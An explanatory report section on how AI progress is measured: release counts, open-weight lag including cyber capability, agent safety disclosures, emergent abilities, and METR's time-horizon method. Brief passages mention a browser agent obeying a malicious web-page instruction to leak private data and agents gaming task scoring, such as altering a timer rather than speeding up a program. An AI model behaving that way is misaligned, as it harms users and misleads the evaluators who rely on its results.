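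Companies also have more ways to release models than before. They can train an existing model further, without repeating the expensive pre-training, and sell it under a new version number. They can offer the same generation in several sizes, as OpenAI did in March 2026 with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano. A competitor's launch gives them a reason to release sooner. On 5 February 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex.

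Large steps can also look ordinary in a count of releases. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 on the ECI, nearly ten points above GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released less than five months earlier. It still counts as one release, as GPT-5.1 does.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight releases matter because a company cannot withdraw them. Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the most recent date when the best closed models were only as good as today's best open-weight model. Epoch AI put the average lag on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

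The May analysis also found an average gap of 8 points. At 14 points a year, closed models would need about seven months to gain 8 points, which is longer than the four-month lag. Both figures can be right if the best score rises in jumps. Suppose the best closed model scored 150 until four months ago, when a new one scored 158. An open-weight model that scores 150 today would be four months and 8 points behind. The lag in months can therefore understate how far behind open-weight models are.

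In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. It falls between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April), a lag of six to seven months. Some of the scores come from only a few tests. By October the best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, had reached 171.

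*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had earlier found a lag of four to seven months. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations.

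AISI concluded that the lag had narrowed from the six to ten months it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Epoch AI's later figure does not necessarily contradict this. GLM-5.2 had caught up with closed models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which AISI describes as some of the largest jumps it has seen. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would repeat those jumps. GLM-5.3 has now come within two points of GPT-5.5, so open-weight models seem able to repeat them, but more slowly. The two organisations also use different tests, which may explain part of the difference between their figures.

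The remaining lag leaves defenders little time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model and remove its safeguards.

Lags also differ between skills. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a furniture assembly test, in which models answer questions about 60 photographs of three builds. When Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. A general index may therefore understate how far open-weight models lag on particular jobs.

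### What companies disclose about their agents

Models are only part of the record, since the same model can appear in dozens of products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls in a row without help, change things in its environment, and handle a range of loosely specified tasks. It also had to have many users or a prominent developer. The 30 are 12 chat products such as Claude Code, five browser agents such as Perplexity's Comet, and 13 tools for automating business processes.

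Developers released or substantially upgraded 24 of the 30 agents in 2024 and 2025. Staufer and colleagues see this as a surge, which fits the cluster of releases in late 2024. But an index of products available on one date leaves out any that developers had already withdrawn, so it will tend to contain mostly recent ones.

Almost all of the agents use GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A single new model can therefore improve many products within weeks, and counting each improved product as a separate advance would exaggerate the pace of progress. Conversely, a model may be able to act as an agent for months before anyone builds a convenient product around it.

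Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent, or 1,350 in all, and found nothing public for 227. Safety had the largest gaps, with 135 of 240 entries empty. Claude Code was the only agent with information for all eight safety entries, while the agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information for one each. The developers of 25 agents published no results from their own safety tests, and 23 agents had no public information about outside testing.

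Only four agents had a safety report on the agent itself, rather than on the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A report on the model can miss dangers that come from the agent's tools, memory and permissions. For example, a browser agent that follows a malicious instruction on a web page might send someone's private data to a stranger, while a chatbot may write a bad answer. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that of the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only four had any published safety evaluation of the agent.

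An empty entry doesn't prove that a company did no testing. Staufer and colleagues used public information and did not test the agents themselves. They gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, and 23% replied, but only four companies made substantive comments. Companies were not much more open about ability, since only nine of the 30 agents came with published results on capability benchmarks. For the other 21, outsiders can date the release but have no published score from the developer showing what the agent could do at the time.

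## Do new abilities appear suddenly?

Some new abilities appear suddenly, but fewer than researchers first reported. Many apparent jumps come from scoring rules that hide gradual improvement. Other jumps remain even under scoring that would show gradual improvement, and researchers can predict these only a short way ahead. People who track AI can't foresee a real jump by extending the trend from weaker models.

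### Abilities missing from small models

The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). An ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. On a graph of score against training compute, scores stay near the level of random guessing and then rise steeply.

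Most of their examples used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a few solved problems followed by a new one. Many of the tasks came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes a graph of scores on arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with up to 6.7 billion parameters got almost everything wrong, and the score jumped at 13 billion. Scores for Google's LaMDA models didn't jump until 68 billion parameters, with about five times as much training compute. The threshold therefore depends on how developers build and train a model, as well as on the task.

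Such jumps can mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the reason. Google's PaLM later succeeded with a similar design and about eight times the training compute.

### How a scoring rule can create a jump

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offers a simpler explanation for many of these graphs. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and is marked correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each symbol right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$.

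| Chance that each symbol is right | Average number right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 0.60 |

The first improvement, from 0.5 to 0.8, is twice as large as the second, but it barely shows in the final column. A short test makes it even harder to see. On 100 questions, the weakest model would have about a 91% chance of getting none right, so a graph would probably show its ability as exactly zero.

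To connect this to model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assumed that a model's average error per token falls smoothly as the number of parameters $N$ grows. For an answer of $L$ tokens, this gives

$$\text{accuracy}(N) \approx p(N)^L, \qquad p(N) = \exp\big(-(N/c)^{\alpha}\big)$$

where $c$ is positive and $\alpha$ is negative. Nothing in the formula changes abruptly, but for long answers the curve looks much like the published jumps.

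Multiple-choice tests can hide progress too. A model scores a point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. It could raise that probability from 5% to 30% and still score zero on the question if it gives a wrong option 35%.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the same outputs showed smooth improvement as the models got larger. Even the smallest model scored above chance when they went back to marking whole answers right or wrong but asked many more questions.

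Over 92% of the BIG-Bench abilities that researchers had labelled as emergent appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or multiple choice. This suggests that the scoring rules cause the jumps, but the evidence is weaker if most of the tasks used those rules anyway. The jumps disappeared in a more direct test, which rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers using the probability it gave to each option.

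Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues produced jumps on purpose. Networks that classified handwritten characters improved smoothly with size, but seemed to gain the ability abruptly when the researchers gave credit only for getting several characters right together. They concluded that some reported emergent abilities are products of the scoring, but did not rule out that language models can have such abilities.

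### Jumps that survive gentler scoring

One reply is that people usually need the whole answer. For example, a phone number with nine of ten digits right reaches the wrong person. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) point out in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that the measure that matters in practice may itself be all-or-nothing. In that case the jump in usefulness is real, even though the model improved gradually. A smoother measure is still useful because it can show the improvement before users notice it.

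Another reply is that partial credit doesn't always remove the jump. Wei and colleagues had already tried it on three tasks with written answers, and the jump appeared under every measure. But Schaeffer and colleagues showed that two of those measures, BLEU and ROUGE, can change sharply when the error rate changes slightly. Wei and colleagues also found that, on all six tasks they examined, the probability that small models gave to the right answers rose gradually while their scores stayed flat.

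*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence for real thresholds. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and compared test scores with pre-training loss instead of model size. The loss is the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so lower is better.

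On eight of 12 tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, including the multiple-choice exam MMLU and the school word problems in GSM8K, models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, which means they gave the right next token a typical probability of about 11%. The threshold was the same for models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, so a small model could reach it by training for longer.

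Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and a similar Chinese exam using two smoother measures, the probability of the right option and the Brier score, and still found the threshold. The Brier score adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options. LaMDA's jumps had disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues used it.

The Brier score can improve without the model learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 100% to a random option averages 1.5. A model that assigns 25% to each option is also guessing, but it gets a better (lower) score of 0.75. Du and colleagues found that the Brier score improved before the threshold, but no further than this level. Some of the smooth progress in other studies could also come from models becoming less overconfident. Wei and colleagues had noticed that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities.

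Improvement began suddenly when the loss fell below 2.2, but scores then climbed gradually. The 2.2 threshold applies only to models trained on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), a study of small models on an artificial prediction task, also reports that abilities appeared at about the same loss regardless of model size.

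### Predicting a jump in advance

Researchers can measure a success rate that is tiny but not zero by sampling more answers from the model. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) describes a method that samples answers until one or two are correct and estimates the rate from the number of attempts. The weakest model in the ten-symbol example would need about 1,000 attempts per success. The method doesn't work for multiple choice, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time.

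Snell and colleagues instead used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. Fine-tuned models start to succeed at a higher pre-training loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt, and more fine-tuning data moves the starting point further. The team described this with the formula

$$E(D) = k(\log D)^{a} + C$$

where $E$ is the loss at which scores start to rise, $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, and $k$, $a$ and $C$ are fitted to the results. Setting $D$ to the handful of examples in a prompt then predicts when models will succeed without fine-tuning.

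The researchers fitted the formula using copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in training, then checked its predictions against models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The method could predict the jump on MMLU using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to show it. The ratio was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for common-sense questions.

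These warnings are short. The largest GPT-3 model used nearly 14 times as much training compute as the next largest, so a fourfold lead would not have been enough to predict the largest model's abilities from the next largest. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth of its compute, but on a task where the smaller models already had some success.

A longer-range approach is to fit trends across many public models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) argued that some jumps look abrupt only because the graphs contain so few models. If a graph shows five models spread over a huge range of compute, a steep but smooth curve can look like a step.

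In one study, researchers collected 77 models and summarised each one's standard benchmark scores in three numbers. When plotted against these numbers, scores on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent followed smooth S-shaped curves. Curves fitted only to weaker models, which used no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, predicted the scores of stronger models well. The team published its curves in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models. The predictions held up, even for Llama 3.1 405B, which used over 400 times the training compute of Llama 2 7B.

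Despite this success, the curves give limited early warning. They predict a model's score on a hard task from its scores on easier ones, so someone has to train the model first or separately predict the easier scores. New techniques can also cause jumps that the curves do not predict. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers, where performance rose sharply once people prompted models to work step by step. Ruan and colleagues could predict how much that technique would help stronger models, but only after someone had invented it.

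### Chance in training

Researchers usually train one model of each size, which can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the chance that a model will learn a skill in training rises steadily across four sizes, from 10% to 40%, 70% and 95%. With one run at each size, the two smaller models might well fail and the two larger ones succeed, and the graph would show a jump between the second and third sizes.

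Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found this pattern by training 200 small models of each size to add long numbers. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add numbers longer than those in training and a group that mostly couldn't. The share of successful runs grew gradually with size, although the most common result jumped. The two groups remained with a continuous measure of error, so harsh scoring doesn't explain the split.

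Researchers found a similar split on MMLU after partly resetting a language model with half a billion parameters and retraining it 80 times. Some of the retrained models scored near zero, far below guessing, because they never learned to give their answers in the required format. Part of the jump on MMLU may therefore come from models learning how to answer multiple-choice questions rather than the subjects themselves.

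*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what changed inside models during ten training runs at each of five sizes, up to 410 million parameters. The ability to continue a repeated sequence appeared at different times in different runs. It appeared earlier on average in larger models, and some small models never gained it. When it did appear, it emerged between one saved copy of the model and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

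Baherwani and colleagues then copied attention patterns from the first successful version into the version just before it. Doing this for 16 attention heads, the units that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that something inside these models changed quickly, but they are far smaller than frontier models.

Such internal changes may also give early warning of new abilities. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) reports using an early internal sign to predict when individual training runs would develop induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. The method raised no false alarms in 18 runs where the researchers had prevented the ability from developing, but with so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15%. Copying text is also much simpler than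 the abilities that worry governments.

### Jumps during reinforcement learning

The jumps described so far come from pre-training, but reinforcement learning can produce them too. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on puzzles that require writing a program to sort robots by the coloured patterns they carry. The team invented the programming language, so the model could not have seen it before. At first the model never produced a fully correct program, even with 128 attempts per puzzle.

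Ordinary pass-or-fail training produced no improvement because no attempt succeeded. Giving partial credit for each test a program passed helped at first, but progress stalled after about 100 steps with almost no complete solutions. The team then started training with partial credit and switched to pass-or-fail rewards. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100%.

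The team used GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a puzzle if every attempt fails, which helps explain the delay and the sudden rise. Each training step used 48 puzzles with 16 attempts at each. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, the model learns from fewer than one puzzle per step on average. At 1% it learns from about seven, and at 10% from about 39. Learning from successes makes further successes more likely, so the model learns from more puzzles at each step and improves faster.

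Errors also compound over steps of reasoning, as in the Tower of Hanoi puzzles. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes models that were trained only on single operations and then tested on problems requiring two to five in a row. If training raises the accuracy of each operation from 60% to 95%, the chance of completing five correctly rises from 8% to 77%. A model can seem to gain a new ability when it has only become more reliable at steps it could already do.

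That explanation fits the view in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) that reinforcement learning mostly strengthens reasoning already present in the base model. It fits the robot puzzles less well, since the model had solved none of them in 128 attempts before training. But Sun and colleagues found the same limit as *OMEGA* on separate tasks about simulating bouncing balls, where trained models still did poorly when a problem required a different kind of solution.

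## How is pace measured by the length of tasks?

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. It defines length as the time a human expert needs, and calls this measure a time horizon. In 2025 it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Its newest measurements, from November 2026, show them doubling about every 3.6 months.

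Unlike the score on a single benchmark, the time a person takes can be measured for almost any task, so researchers can compare very weak and very strong models on one scale.

### Timing experts and running agents

The original test, described in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), has 170 tasks from three collections. Sixty-six are single steps that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out the file of shell commands from four file names. Another 97 come from HCAST, a set of software tasks that take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to fix the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster. The remaining seven are machine-learning research problems from RE-Bench, each rated at eight hours.

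The team timed skilled professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. The professionals made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts. If two people took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, whereas the ordinary average is 2.5. The team used its own estimates for the 21 tasks that had no timings.

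Many attempts failed. Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, and the others did not count towards the human times.

Next, the team put each model in a scaffold and had it attempt every task about eight times. Software scored the results. Where a task allowed partial scores, the team set a pass mark at the level of human performance, so every attempt counted as a success or a failure. The team gave similar tasks less weight. Each task in a family of $n$ had a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$, so nine similar tasks counted as much as three unrelated ones.

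### From success rates to a horizon

Agents usually succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to this decline:

$$p(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the task's human time, and $h$ and $\beta$ are fitted to the agent's results. When $t = h$, the part in brackets is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% horizon. The number $\beta$ sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

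Suppose the fit for an imaginary agent gives $h$ = 120 minutes and $\beta$ = 0.6. A 30-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the predicted success rate is $\sigma(0.6 \times 2)$, or about 77%. An eight-hour task is two doublings above it, and the prediction falls to 23%. To find the 80% horizon, we set $p$ to 0.8 and solve for $t$. Since $\sigma(x) = 0.8$ when $x = \ln 4 \approx 1.386$,

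$$t_{80} = 120 \times 2^{-1.386/0.6} \approx 24 \text{ minutes}$$

The same agent therefore has a horizon of two hours at 50% and 24 minutes at 80%. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps in real agents, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. If an agent made fatal mistakes at a constant rate, its 80% horizon would be about 32% of its 50% horizon, or 19 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Success rates fall more gradually than that as tasks get longer, as we would expect if some tasks of a given length are much harder for agents than others.

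The imaginary agent's 99% horizon would be about 36 seconds. METR does not report horizons at this level because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could determine the result.

The last step is to plot each frontier model's horizon against its release date $d$ and fit a straight line to the logarithms:

$$\log_2 h = a + \frac{d}{T}$$

$T$ is the doubling time. The horizon estimates don't use release dates, so the exponential growth comes from the data, not from the shape of each agent's curve.

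### Results from 2025 and 2026

Kwa and colleagues estimated a horizon of two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, from April 2025. Horizons doubled every 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240), which is about 3.4-fold growth a year. The 80% horizons doubled every 204 days, so the choice of success rate hardly affected the trend.

The team also read transcripts of failed runs to see what had improved. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 repeated unsuccessful actions in 12 of 31 failed runs. The reasoning model o1 did so in only 2 of 32, though its failures came on harder tasks.

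METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1*. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, partly because some were confusing or easy to cheat on. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 (with an interval of 107 to 161), or growth of about 6.9 times a year. For models released since 2024, it was 89 days.

Much of this change came from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the added tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The doubling time from 2019 onwards was 196 days under both suites, but this is weak confirmation because METR had not retested the three earliest models and the two sets of data overlap. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) counts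 155 tasks and 1,707 runs that appear in both.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
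| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |

The first five rows are METR's January figures, which predate a correction. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours in February 2026. On 3 March it fixed a mistake in its regularisation and the estimate fell to about 12 hours, according to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Regularisation is a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from becoming too steep. If an agent passes most tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length, so too strong a penalty can inflate the horizon.

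By then the suite had few hard tasks left, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) calls it nearly saturated. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, measured at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on this suite. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study that extrapolates METR's data, follows METR's rule of leaving such models out of the trend line.

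Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite adds tasks that take people far longer and open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on the open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites The Information for the main results: GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

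A doubling every 3.6 months means growth of about ten times a year. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, within January's interval of 107 to 161 days, so the new figure alone doesn't show that progress has sped up again. METR's original chart showed a doubling every seven months, not every four months as both news reports say. Four months is roughly January's estimate for models since 2023.

### Common misreadings

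A two-hour horizon refers to how long a person would take to do a task, not how long an agent can work alone. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A long run doesn't imply a long horizon either. Anthropic's enzyme search ran for most of a day, but many agents shared the work. METR would likewise count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could solve them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

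Like the average scores on τ-bench, the 50% success rate doesn't show which tasks an agent solves dependably. GPT-5, whose horizon was estimated at 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found the same pattern across 26 models. If runs were independent, the fitted curves would imply that about 60% of sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%. Running an agent again on a task it has just failed is therefore less likely to help than the curves suggest.

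The human experts are skilled but new to each task, and METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors. In a small experiment on METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained the code. Agents' success rates matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times. A maintainer might therefore need only 7 to 24 minutes for a task that METR would rate at two hours.

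METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that software can score, so an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do any job with an eight-hour day. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the work. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both.

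Finally, METR's chart isn't a complete record of the best models. A full evaluation takes one to two weeks or more, and METR skips some releases. In mid-2026 it still listed no horizon for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7. A gap between points may only mean that METR didn't have time to evaluate the models released in that period.

### Few long tasks and doubtful successes

The January suite has 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14 in the original. METR had timed people on only five of the 31, compared with six of the original 14. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the human times across the whole suite are experts' estimates.

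This explains the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Its upper end of 66 hours is more than 12 times its lower end of 5.3 hours, a range of about 3.6 doublings, or roughly 16 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). When an agent passes nearly every task, the data contain little information about where its success rate would drop to 50%, just as an eye chart can't measure the sight of someone who reads the bottom line easily.

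The trend is more certain than these intervals suggest, because the errors affect all models together. If the long tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI, the horizon of every strong model is overestimated. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the line than in any single point on it.

Scaffolds add some noise to horizon estimates. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the original tasks in both the old and new systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. All the new estimates stayed within the old confidence intervals, and according to METR, the new software accounts for only a small part of the January changes in the estimates.

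Some runs satisfy the scoring software without doing the task. For example, an agent told to make a program faster might change the timer instead. METR searches for such runs with language models, keywords and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious ones and rescore them where necessary. This helps correct false successes but makes the measurement more dependent on judgement. Because there are so few long tasks, a few of these decisions could noticeably change a strong model's horizon.

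### Is every doubling equally hard?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the January suite. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it, using item response theory, the statistical method that examiners use to estimate the ability of students and the difficulty of questions together. In the main part of their model,

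$$\log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \alpha_j - \beta\,\theta_i, \qquad \theta_i = f(\log_2 t_i) + \text{error}_i$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the ability of model $j$, $\theta_i$ is the difficulty of task $i$, and $t_i$ is its human time. Under METR's assumption, $f$ is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian let it bend, as long as it never went down.

The fitted curve was close to straight except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was on average hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3 minutes. A model therefore needs much less extra ability to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

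To check that the bend was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their method beat a version of METR's on all 12 accuracy measures. That version uses the same slope $\beta$ for every agent, which METR had found predicts better than the original's separate slope for each agent. The new estimates differ most from METR's for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o, and some fall outside METR's confidence intervals.

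These results cast more doubt on the chart's values in minutes than on its trend. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted the abilities $\alpha_j$ directly and rescaled them, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons. An agent's estimate depends on its results on every task, and the flat stretch is short enough that a straight line still ranks and spaces the models well. METR's chart may therefore show the growth in ability well, even though some of its time labels are wrong.

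The published tasks go up to about 30 hours, and beyond that the relationship between task length and difficulty could change again. If week-long software projects turned out to be only slightly harder for agents than day-long ones, a small gain in ability would raise horizons a lot.

### Why doubling times are more reliable than horizons

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from 29 November, examined a different weakness in METR's method, which treats each task's human time as exact even when it comes from a few attempts or a guess. Including this uncertainty made the confidence intervals for horizons 14% wider. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

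Simple algebra explains most of the contrast. Suppose the true human times are all $c$ times METR's. Every horizon is then $c$ times longer as well, and

$$\log_2(ch) = \log_2 c + \log_2 h$$

Every point on the chart moves up by the same distance, so the slope stays the same. With $c$ = 2.3, the shift is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, models would have reached any given horizon about five months earlier than METR's chart shows.

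One such error comes from leaving out failed human attempts. METR averages only the successful times, but someone who gives up after six hours would probably have needed longer than that to finish. Including the failures raised horizons by 28 to 47%. But METR's contractors lacked the background knowledge of people who do similar work every day, so their times are probably too long for such people. Including failures gives a better estimate for a typical newcomer, while adjusting for background knowledge gives an estimate for an experienced insider.

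Errors that grow with the length of the task would distort the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, and asked METR for the data. If stronger professionals did get the harder tasks, the recorded times for long tasks are too short for an average professional. Suppose METR's times are correct for one-minute tasks but half of what they should be for 16-hour tasks, with the error growing steadily in between. METR's range from one minute to 16 hours would then span 10.9 doublings instead of 9.9, and the true doubling time would be about 9% shorter than METR's. Even this twofold error would change the doubling time less than METR's January revision of its tasks did.

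### Horizons in other kinds of work

In July 2025 METR applied the method to existing benchmarks in other fields. Horizons were an hour or more on many tests of coding and reasoning, but only about two minutes on visual computer use. METR suggested that poor tools for controlling the screen might partly explain the short horizon on computer use. The two-minute figure is now out of date, because the best agents have overtaken the student participants on OSWorld, one of the benchmarks used to estimate it. Horizons grew exponentially in most fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

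Even within software, the measured pace depends on where the human times come from. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software issues, Kwa and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. The human times for SWE-bench Verified are estimates for an engineer who already knows the code, and they were especially low for the easiest issues compared with the times contractors actually took. This makes the horizons of weak models too short, so later models seem to have improved faster than they did. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applies the method to mathematical programming problems and similarly warns that its horizons depend on the human baseline and type of task.

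The method also works only if the time a task takes people is a reasonable guide to its difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that it is a good guide for METR's software tasks overall, but METR found only a weak link between time and difficulty for questions about videos. Someone may have to watch a two-hour film to answer a question about the colour of a car in one scene, although the question is easy once the car appears. A model that answers it would get credit for a two-hour task.

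## How are many tests joined into one scale?

Researchers can link tests statistically if some models have scores on more than one of them. This produces a single scale that covers several years of models, and nobody has to time human experts as METR does. The best-known such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), ranks models well, but the distances between its scores depend on assumptions that are hard to check. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed tracking progress by how well a model predicts text, which requires no test questions.

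### How long a test lasts

Models passed the human baseline of GLUE, a set of nine language tests, little more than a year after its release in April 2018. They passed the human baseline of SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder replacement from 2019, in January 2021.

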